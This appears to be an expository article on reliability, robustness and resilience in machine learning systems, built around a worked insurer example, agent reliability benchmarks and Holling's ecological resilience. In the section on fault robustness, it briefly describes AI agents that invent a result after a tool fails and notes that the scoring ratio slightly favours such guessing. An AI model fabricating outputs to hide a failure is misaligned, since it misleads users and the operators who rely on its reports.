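# Reliability, robustness and resilience in machine learning systems, and whether resilience should reveal degradation

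## How a learned system fails, and who finds out

A learned system is a computer system that includes at least one component whose behaviour came from data, along with the ordinary software and people around it. Examples include a spam filter, a bank's credit-scoring model and a program that outlines the kidneys on a CT scan. Engineers judge such systems by three qualities whose names come from older branches of engineering. Reliability means delivering correct service steadily under the conditions the designers planned for. Robustness means keeping the service correct when inputs or surroundings depart from those conditions. Resilience means continuing the service, perhaps at a lower level, or recovering it after something has gone wrong. These are working definitions, and researchers dispute all three. For example, *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) counts both dependability and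 security as parts of resilience, while Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, ties the word to whether a financial firm's services survive disruption.

Much of resilience consists of handling failures so that the user still gets an answer, for example by retrying a failed request or switching to a backup model. The user never learns that anything went wrong, and engineers disagree about whether the user, or anyone else, should find out. Their disagreement is hard to state without terms for what goes wrong inside a system and what is visible from outside.

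### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in a way that later surveys still borrow. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, since somebody has to decide where to stop looking for causes. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active when it produces an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later value overwrites the bad one or the system never needs it.

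For example, an insurer might scan paper claim forms and use a classifier, fitted to past decisions, to accept or reject each one. An overnight update from the scanner's manufacturer could then change the file format, switching the treatment date from month-first to day-first.

The claims software reads the first number in a date as the month and never checks. That assumption has been in the code since installation and did no harm until the date format changed. Avižienis and colleagues would class it as a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage. The new format is the external fault. A form for treatment on 3 June now carries 03/06, which the software stores as 6 March. The stored date is an error, and it leads to another. The customer's policy began on 1 April, so the treatment seems to have taken place before the cover started, and the classifier gives the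 claim a low score. Nobody outside the system could notice anything until it sends a rejection letter for a valid claim, which is when the error becomes a failure.

The same fault affects other claims differently. A treatment date of 6 June comes out right, because 06/06 is the same in either order, and no error arises. A date of 25 June produces a month numbered 25, which the software cannot store, so it stops and shows an error message.

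The chain can also repeat one level up. A payments program receives the rejection and closes the file, and for that program the classifier's failure is an external fault. The scanner works as its manufacturer intended. Whether anything "failed" before the claims software received the form depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

A similar failure occurred at the Mayo Clinic, where a radiology team runs 17 of its own algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that a change to the text description of an MRI series broke the rules that routed images to one algorithm, which traces nerve fibres. The team noticed that no images were arriving because the algorithm's weekly run count fell to zero, and it later rewrote the rules. A run count would not reveal the insurer's failure, because its software still processes as many forms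 as before.

The order of the three words differs between standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary standard for software engineering. In that standard, an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes first. The insurer's story follows the 2004 order, which starts with the fault.

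Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by what an observer could notice. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it comes too early or too late. A failure is signalled if the system detects the loss and sends a warning, and unsignalled if it does not. The 25 June claim ends in a signalled failure, and the 3 June claim ends in an unsignalled one. Detectors can fail too, by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss. A system that has lost some functions may continue in a degraded mode, with slow, limited or emergency service. More generally, degradation is a loss of quality or capability short of total failure.

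In 2004, "silent failure" meant that no output arrived at all. In recent writing on AI, it usually means that output arrives but is wrong, and the responsible people or programs get no usable signal of the error.

### Where the chain fits badly

Correct service requires a standard of correctness, and learned systems often lack a complete one. Avižienis and colleagues judged failure against a system's function, what it is for, because the written specification may itself be wrong, and they accepted that failures "can be subjective and disputable". With learned systems, people may also dispute whether there is a specification at all. In the dialogue in *Miscomputation in software* (2017), the speakers cannot settle whether a bad result from Google Translate breaks any specification, since "do an accurate translation" is closer to a marketing slogan. The insurer's classifier does have a standard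 of sorts, which is to reject the claims that experienced clerks used to reject. If the clerks were too harsh on one kind of claim, a classifier that copies them meets its specification but fails in its function.

Some wrong answers have no fault behind them. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) explains that a misclassification does not necessarily point to a bug, because statistical models cannot guarantee 100% accuracy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that many experts would as readily call such mistakes features of machine learning as bugs. Suppose the insurer's classifier wrongly rejects 2 valid claims in 100 on an ordinary day and 5 in 100 after the scanner update. Two in every five wrongful rejections after the update would have happened anyway, and a claimant's letter does not show which kind of rejection it concerns. The fault is visible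 only in the error rate, which nobody can compute without knowing the right answers.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines a safety standard for car electronics, is more reassuring, concluding that existing methods of failure analysis should apply to machine learning. The paper accepts that machine learning has its own faults, in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But it argues that these can only raise the component's error rate, and that most software failures are wrong outputs anyway. That seems fair as a description of individual failures, but it leaves out the work of tracing a failure back to its fault, which is much harder when some wrong outputs aren't caused by a fault.

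A model can also work as trained while the software around it fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in which a logging bug put server error messages among the notes that a language model had to summarise. The model produced a confident analysis of an industry crisis that had not happened. Wu judges that the model "behaved exactly as trained" and that the fault lay in the input the system gave it.

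The third misfit concerns time. Conventional monitoring checks whether a service is up or down. Shelby describes silent degradation, in which a model keeps returning outputs on time and in the expected format while they become less accurate. In Shelby's example, a bank moves into a new customer segment, and its credit model still scores every application within the allowed time. Every availability metric stays normal, but the scores no longer match the new customers' risk. If the bank defines disruption by the length of an outage, it records no breach. Distributed systems engineers call a related problem gray failure.

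*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14.5% of severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services as invalid inference, meaning that the service returns a bad result without an error. The cause may lie outside the model. Worn-out graphics processors, for example, can produce gibberish. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, divides its entries into loud and silent failures and notes that loud ones get fixed because monitoring catches them. Silent failures persist and are also missing from catalogues, so published lists probably understate how common they are.

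### Drift

The most common explanation for slow decline is drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the insurer starts selling policies in a region with different hospitals, the forms change, which is called data drift. If it begins to cover a treatment it used to exclude, the correct answers change even though the forms do not, which is called concept drift. In radiology, Cook and colleagues list new scanners, new detector technologies and altered imaging protocols among the causes of drift.

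Drift can be ordinary. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), one informatician says that when the team checks whether its predictions are drifting, "they always do", partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. Drift can also appear after a careful evaluation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When its evaluators then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

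Drift is hard to place in the chain because no component has broken. One can call the change in the world an external fault, or blame whoever did not retrain or recalibrate the model, since Avižienis and colleagues count omissions as faults. The choice affects who has to act, and in hospitals often nobody does. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way of monitoring it, so a model may stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed.

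### Who finds out

People often notice a failure before any monitor does. Chen and colleagues found that people, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% of incidents in its other cloud services. Some of that gap exists because the generative AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

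The remaining figures are weaker. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and similar records. Of these, 19 raised no alert and came to light through an audit, a review or a complaint. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI. In Wu's assistant, a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures while thousands of automated tests kept passing. But Wu studied one system and only the 22 incidents that had escaped its automated checks, so the figure indicates who catches failures the tests miss, but not how often the tests miss them. The 21 experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed mostly said that failures were discovered by luck. At one institution, a laboratory system gave wrong results for six months until a researcher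 remarked that the data made no sense.

"A person" is too coarse a category for what follows. A report of a fault can go to four kinds of recipient:

- The user receives the service. For the insurer this is the claimant.
- The operator runs the system and has the power to repair it.
- The auditor examines evidence afterwards against stated criteria.
- The downstream program takes the system's output as its own input, as the payments program does.

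Avižienis and colleagues distinguish users, who may be people or other systems, from administrators, who have authority to modify and repair the system. They have no separate category for auditors, who neither receive the service nor run it.

Masking means absorbing a fault so that a given recipient sees no sign of it. Disclosure means telling a named recipient that a fault or a degradation has occurred. The same mechanism can mask a fault from one recipient and disclose it to another. Suppose the insurer adds a fallback, meaning a substitute path for when the main one fails. If a treatment date falls outside the policy period, the software reads the form again with an older, slower program that handles either date order. This masks the fault from the claimant, who gets the right decision a few seconds late and sees nothing unusual, and from the payments program, which receives an approval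 and a success code identical to any other. It discloses the fault to the operator, who gets a daily count of second readings that jumps on the morning after the scanner update, and to the auditor, who can find an entry for each affected claim if the insurer keeps the log.

Real systems also give different people different information about failures. At the Mayo Clinic, IT staff get email alerts about technical failures, leadership gets dashboards, and a committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm. One algorithm there, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed. Specialists then drew the outlines by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists knew about the failures and documented many of them in support tickets, but someone who saw only the finished 3D rendering would have had little reason to suspect a failure.

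Recording a failure does not disclose it if nobody reads the record. A component of Wu's assistant could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the log line, so the operator, who could have fixed the problem on the first day, did not find out. An auditor could still have found the line later. Auditors can lose their evidence too. Hospitals check radiologists' work partly by comparing one reading of a scan with another, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check is no longer possible once software reports normal scans without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists keep reading a random selection of them.

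The dispute over resilience is therefore about which of the four recipients should learn of an absorbed fault, how soon and in what detail. The case for telling operators is old. Avižienis and colleagues warned that masking can conceal a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", which is why practical designs usually combine it with error detection. If the insurer's operator is never told about the second readings and retires the old program to save money, the wrongful rejections begin the same day. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) notes that fault tolerance can leave faults undiscovered for some time. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) calls for transparent accounts of degradation and recovery to support accountability and regulatory compliance, and lists them as an open challenge.

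But every report takes someone's attention. In the Microsoft data, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for generative AI were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues observe that these needless investigations delay work on real incidents. A claimant who reads that the insurer's software needed a second attempt can't use that information and may trust a correct decision less.

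Much of what the two sides want is compatible, because a system can hide a fault from claimants and still report it to operators. They conflict when they have the same recipient in mind, such as a claimant who might contest a decision if she knew that a fallback had made it, or an operator who already gets more alerts than anyone can read.

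## Reliability and robustness: definitions and measurements

The insurer from the previous section can measure the reliability of its claims software by estimating how often the software will be wrong on the claims that arrive. It can measure robustness by estimating how much worse the software gets when something about those claims changes. Both terms have exact definitions, but researchers who study AI agents also use "reliability" more broadly, for a profile of good behaviour that includes robustness. Most reliability and robustness scores are the same whether a system reports a fault or hides it.

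### Reliability as a probability

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the moment of the first failure, the reliability over a period t is

R(t) = P(T > t)

A figure such as 99% therefore means little until someone adds for how long and under what conditions.

The definition suits hardware, which wears out at uncertain times. Software doesn't wear out, and a fixed program usually gives the same output for the same input, so it is less obvious where the probability comes from. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the traditional answer. Assessors don't know which inputs trigger failures, and they don't know which inputs will arrive. They describe the second kind of uncertainty with an operational profile, a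 probability distribution over the inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. The probability of failure on the next input is then

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

Machine learning has a close counterpart in the expected error, or risk, of a model f:

Risk(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is the correct output, and the loss L measures how bad the model's answer is. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the inputs follow the operational profile, the risk equals p. Developers estimate the risk on test data they collected earlier. The estimate holds in service only if the inputs there follow the same distribution as the test data.

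Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 1% of valid dental claims and 6% of valid hospital claims. At an insurer where 80% of valid claims are dental and the rest are hospital claims, its error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. At another insurer, where the proportions are reversed, the same classifier has an error rate of 5%. This 3-percentage-point difference is as large as the rise that followed the scanner update, but no fault caused it. Zhao calls reliability user-specific in this sense.

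Counting faults is a poor substitute for estimating p. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

To estimate reliability, testers have to sample cases in proportion to how often they occur in use, or reweight the results afterwards, rather than choose hard and suspicious cases as they would to find faults. Zhao places challenge benchmarks for language models closer to fault-finding, so a score of 90% on one doesn't imply that a given user will see one failure in ten.

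Small error rates add up over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile. If the probability of failure on each task is p, the reliability over n tasks is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 2%, the first insurer's chance of handling 50 valid claims without a wrongful rejection is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

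If the system handles 300 independent test claims without a failure, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 only about one time in twenty. The claims must be independent for this calculation to hold. When a scanner changes its date format, every form from that scanner has the same problem, so 300 forms from one morning contain much less information than 300 forms from 300 mornings. A later change to the software or its surroundings can also invalidate the estimate.

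Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a reliability claim to define failure, state the operating conditions it covers, and provide evidence. Their definition of failure includes correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning as well as wrong answers. They count a system's behaviour as reliable if it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and either abstains (declines to answer) or passes the case to a person. Few of the scores in current use treat these cases the same way.

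### What a robustness claim has to name

Robustness puts a ceiling on loss across a stated set of changes. Let U be the set of data distributions the claim covers, and let ε be the largest acceptable expected loss. The model f is robust over U if

max over Q in U of E_Q[L(f(X), Y)] ≤ ε

where E_Q is the average when the data follow distribution Q. For small changes to a single input, such as noise added to an image, the set contains altered copies of that input. The condition is then that the loss stays at or below ε on every copy.

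Expected error weights each situation by how often it occurs, while robustness depends on the worst situation in the set, however rare. If one scanner in a thousand switches its date order, the switch hardly affects the insurer's expected error. But if U includes both date orders, that one scanner makes the robustness claim false.

The statement "the classifier is robust" is therefore empty without a target (the thing that must stay stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), the range of changes covered, and a tolerance (how far the target may move). For the insurer, a complete claim would be that the rate of wrongful rejections rises by no more than one percentage point when forms are scanned at a tilt of up to three degrees.

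The classifier could satisfy that robustness claim and still fail on date order, where the rate rose from 2% to 5%. With a tolerance of five points, it would pass on date order too. The choice of target matters just as much, because a program that rejects every claim has perfectly stable outputs, whatever is on the form. No useful robustness claim can cover every possible change, because any fixed model does badly under some conditions.

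In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners to work out what a robustness audit should cover. They say a robustness claim has to identify the system or component, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. One of their examples is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel values) of a stated severity. Passing that test provides no evidence of how well the classifier handles fog or blur.

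Experiments on older vision models suggest this caution is necessary. A Stanford team, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested more than 500 models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite images. It scored them on five qualities, including accuracy on slightly unfamiliar data, recognition of very unfamiliar data and resistance to deliberately altered images. Almost every change to the training method improved only one of the five. For example, training on edited copies of the images affected performance on slightly unfamiliar data but gave no clear improvement in recognising very unfamiliar data. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broader task, which raised the team's combined score by over 10%.

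### Sorting failures by cause

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes model failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness, and bases its formal definitions of failure on that division. The division is useful in practice because the two causes call for different repairs. A model that is often wrong on ordinary inputs may need more or better training data, while a model that fails when the inputs change may need protection against that particular change.

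One way to draw such a line with the formulas above is to ask whether the failure occurs under the conditions the designers planned for. For the insurer, the 2 wrongful rejections in 100 on an ordinary day are failures of reliability, and the 3 extra ones after the scanner update are failures of robustness. To tell which kind a given rejection is, the insurer can restore the old date order and run the form again. If the classifier now accepts the claim, the date change caused the rejection. This test works only when someone knows what changed and can undo it.

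*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) rejects the separation, at least for safety. It argues that fragile behaviour under disturbed inputs comes from an inadequate description of the operating conditions and the inputs to expect in them. Conventional aviation software gets the same treatment, where a lack of robustness counts as a defect in the requirements. The paper therefore proposes to put both kinds of failure into one expected error and split it afterwards:

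R(f) = R_r(f) + R_g(f)

The first term is the share of the error that comes from a lack of robustness, and the second is the rest. The paper suggests this split for future work but doesn't test it.

The proposal is right that the boundary between the two kinds of failure depends on the specification. If the insurer's requirements had listed both date orders, the scanner update would have been an ordinary condition and the rejections ordinary errors. But calculating a single expected error requires a probability for every condition, and nobody at the insurer could have said how likely the manufacturer was to change the date format. A robustness claim is useful in that situation because it requires only a list of changes, not an estimate of how often they happen.

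### A wider meaning for AI agents

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, and ordinary code called a harness carries them out and returns the results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed operational profile. Its operating conditions also keep changing.

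They propose "a working operationalization" rather than a new definition. It has four dimensions and twelve measures. They took the dimensions from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

| Dimension | Question | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost |
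| Robustness | Does its accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, separation of successes from failures, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How much harm can its failures do? | Tasks completed without breaking a rule, and the severity of any violations |

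In this scheme robustness is part of reliability, whereas Heim and colleagues treat it as the alternative to reliability. Calling a system "reliable but not robust" is therefore close to a contradiction here, though it makes sense in Heim and colleagues' terms. Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score and report safety separately, since an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They leave out uptime and ease of repair, which depend mostly on the infrastructure that serves the model.

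Zhao argues that open-ended tasks, changing conditions and disputed outcomes make reliability harder to model but don't change its meaning. Part of the disagreement is about who is measuring reliability. An insurer that uses an agent for one job can study its own records and write down an operational profile. A company that sells a general assistant to millions of people can't do this with much confidence, and behavioural measures may be the best it can manage for now.

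### Two agents with the same accuracy

Outcome consistency shows what the wider scheme adds to accuracy. Each of T tasks runs several times, and p_t is the share of runs on task t that succeed. The score is

C_out = (1/T) · Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Dividing the variance by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

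Two hypothetical agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 40 of its 50 runs. Agent A solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two. Its consistency is 1, because each task contributes either (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 or (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. Agent B solves each task in four of its five runs. Each task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so its consistency is 0.36.

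Both agents have an accuracy of 80%. The operator can send the two tasks that A always fails to a person and automate the rest, but B might fail any task on any run. Retrying helps only B, and only if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. If B's runs are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (called pass@4 in benchmarks) is 99.8%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. For A, both figures are 80%.

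*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds two patterns of failure in agents built on 11 families of frontier models. On tasks that an agent always fails, it tends to follow the wrong sequence of tools each time, which suggests that it lacks the ability. On tasks that it sometimes solves, its path varies most from run to run, and failing runs gradually depart from the sequence that successful runs share. Guidance towards that shared sequence should therefore help most on tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

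An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Five runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the resulting error inflates the consistency score on average. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

### What the experiment found

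Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the experiment used the 165 in its validation split. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and an agent succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the experiment used the 26 they had verified.

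Each agent ran each task five times. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with simulated tool faults that occurred on each call with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked for rule violations.

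Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, meaning that the models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and their violations on τ-bench were usually wrong charges or refunds.

Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents improved at identifying their own failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, discarding the lowest-confidence answers helped most models no more than discarding answers at random.

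Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to tool faults and changed formats, but some still lost accuracy when a user phrased the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a technical failure seems like a bigger problem than a rewording. The way they injected the faults partly explains this, as the end of this section shows.

The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each used a single harness. Another language model judged safety and could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in settings that maximise accuracy. Readers also found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so numbers quoted from that version need checking.

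Rabanser and colleagues reply to two objections. One is that reliability will improve without separate work as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect. At any accuracy below 100%, two agents can fail in different ways, as A and B do.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. The paper accepts this and advises users to drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose. The advice is sensible, but it makes an overall score hard to interpret without knowing that purpose.

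### When accuracy is already high

The first objection has become more serious as models have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, almost all of them newer, on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

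If c of the six answers are correct, pass^4 is the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The measure is strict. Six correct answers give 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the four results in a family to get the probability that sixteen answers, four to each question, are all correct.

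The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Inconsistency explains only part of the drop. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 on individual questions was 97.5%, almost the same as its single-answer score, so it seldom alternated between right and wrong answers to the same question, and most of its failures were consistent, like agent A's. Such a model would get nearly full marks for outcome consistency as Rabanser and colleagues define it, because their measure rewards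 getting the same result every time, even if that result is wrong, while Kelly and colleagues' measure rewards being right every time.

Their families also test robustness to small changes in a question, and those results are less reassuring. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In most families where one of the best 12 models failed at all, it had failures on just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A developer who had tested only those three would have concluded that the model had the skill.

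These results give the first objection some support, because better models seem to be more reliable on tasks like these. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was 80.1 points for the weakest model and 7.6 for the strongest, and models rank almost the same by single answers as by families. But a gap of 7.6 points on easy questions would still be a problem for an unattended system that handles thousands of cases a day.

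Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and they required failures on the variants too. The benchmark is therefore a fault-finding test in Zhao's sense, and its results don't estimate how often such a system would fail. People also made mistakes. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four testers could solve.

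The scoring also ignores whether a wrong answer came with a warning. When Anthropic's models failed a question, a sampled answer expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. All of these answers scored zero, which may be right for easy questions. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedge when correct, so the doubt may carry no information. But a user who reads "I may have miscounted" has at least been warned that the answer could be wrong, unlike a user who sees only the wrong number.

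### What fault robustness leaves out

Fault robustness is the measure closest to the dispute over masking. Rabanser and colleagues run the tasks normally, run them again with simulated faults, and divide the second accuracy by the first:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest fare on three websites, and the connection to one of them times out. It tries again, gets the fare and gives the right answer. A second agent does the same but also reports the retry. Both answers count as correct, so the ratio is the same. Now suppose the site never responds. One agent invents a fare and names the wrong airline, while the other says it could not reach the site and declines to choose. Both count as wrong. An agent that reports every fault and an agent that reports none can therefore both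 score 0.95.

The ratio even slightly favours guessing, since an invented fare sometimes leads to the right answer and an abstention never does. Pan and colleagues would count the abstention as reliable behaviour and the invented fare as a failure. A later section covers how often agents invent results after a tool fault.

The paper describes a robust agent as doing more than the ratio measures. In one example, a research assistant retries a failed search, switches to another search engine and notes in its final report that one source was unavailable. The formula has no term for the note. Other measures in the paper, which don't affect the fault score, could capture some of the difference between agents that disclose failures and agents that don't. The confidence question prompts the agent to consider any errors it encountered, and the safety check on GAIA counts fabricated information as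 a violation.

The fault test also did a good deal of masking itself. In the published procedure, code around each tool call injects a fault with probability 0.2 and then makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail, so the probability per call is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten tool calls in a task has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault at all. Of the faults it does see, nine in ten are timeouts, server errors, usage limits or lost connections, which are hard to mistake for real data. Only one in ten is a truncated, malformed or empty response.

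Near-perfect scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with faults. They mostly show that agents do well when the surrounding code handles nine in ten faults before they reach the agent. The test reasonably represents many deployed systems, which also retry failed calls automatically, but it leaves the agent's own response to faults largely untested.

A score can take reporting into account. In Zhao's sum, F(x) is 1 whenever the system fails to provide the required service, and the people who write the requirements decide what that service includes. The insurer could require that every second reading of a form appear in the operator's daily count. A correct decision that relied on an unreported second reading would then be a failure and lower the measured reliability.

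## Resilience, and how the three definitions compare

The robustness measures in the previous section record how far performance falls when conditions change, but not how long it stays low or whether it recovers. Most engineers who talk about resilience have those last two things in mind. Ecologists often use the word in a sense that allows a system to be resilient without settling back into any fixed state.

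### Returning and persisting

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties of ecosystems. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist while keeping the same relationships between the system's parts.

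Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that eats the fir forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare between outbreaks. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of dry years. It destroys much of the fir and leaves most of the spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back. Insect numbers swing enormously, so the forest has very low stability, but the swings keep all the tree species in the forest and renew the budworm's food supply. Holling concluded that the forest is highly resilient because it is unstable.

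Researchers later used "resilience" for both properties, so Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, called the ability to return "engineering resilience" and the ability to persist "ecological resilience". Engineering resilience depends on how strongly a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to equilibrium. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before different variables and processes begin to control its behaviour.

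A system's resilience can fall while its performance stays high. In the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze in intense bursts, which favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. The quiet periods between bursts favoured more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing. A rancher who watched only production would have seen a short-term improvement, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, until a drought that the old grassland would have survived could turn the land into shrubland.

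Holling traces the two definitions to different assumptions about how many stable states a system has. If there is only one, the only thing to measure is how well the system returns to it. When there are several, how close the system is to tipping into another matters more. Engineers usually design for a single acceptable state, so they tend to think of resilience as returning to that state.

That assumption can fail for learned systems. Suppose the insurer regularly retrains its claims classifier on recent decisions, including the classifier's own. After the scanner update, the training data would contain many wrongful rejections, and the classifier could learn to reject similar claims even when the dates are right. Correcting the date order would then not restore the old error rate, because the system would have settled into a second stable state.

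### Change and surprise

For decades, "resilient" meant little more than "fault-tolerant" in computing. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, defines resilience more specifically as "persistence of dependability when facing changes", a definition that dates from 2008. A dependable system delivers service that people can justifiably trust, and it avoids failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe. Dacier quotes a version that includes justified trust in the definition: "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes".

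In Laprie's scheme, reliability is one of six attributes of dependability, along with availability, safety, confidentiality, integrity and maintainability. Robustness is the persistence of dependability despite external faults, and resilience is its persistence despite changes. Laprie therefore distinguishes the two by what the system has to withstand, not by whether it recovers. The changes can affect the system's function, environment or technology. They may be foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen, and may take seconds or years.

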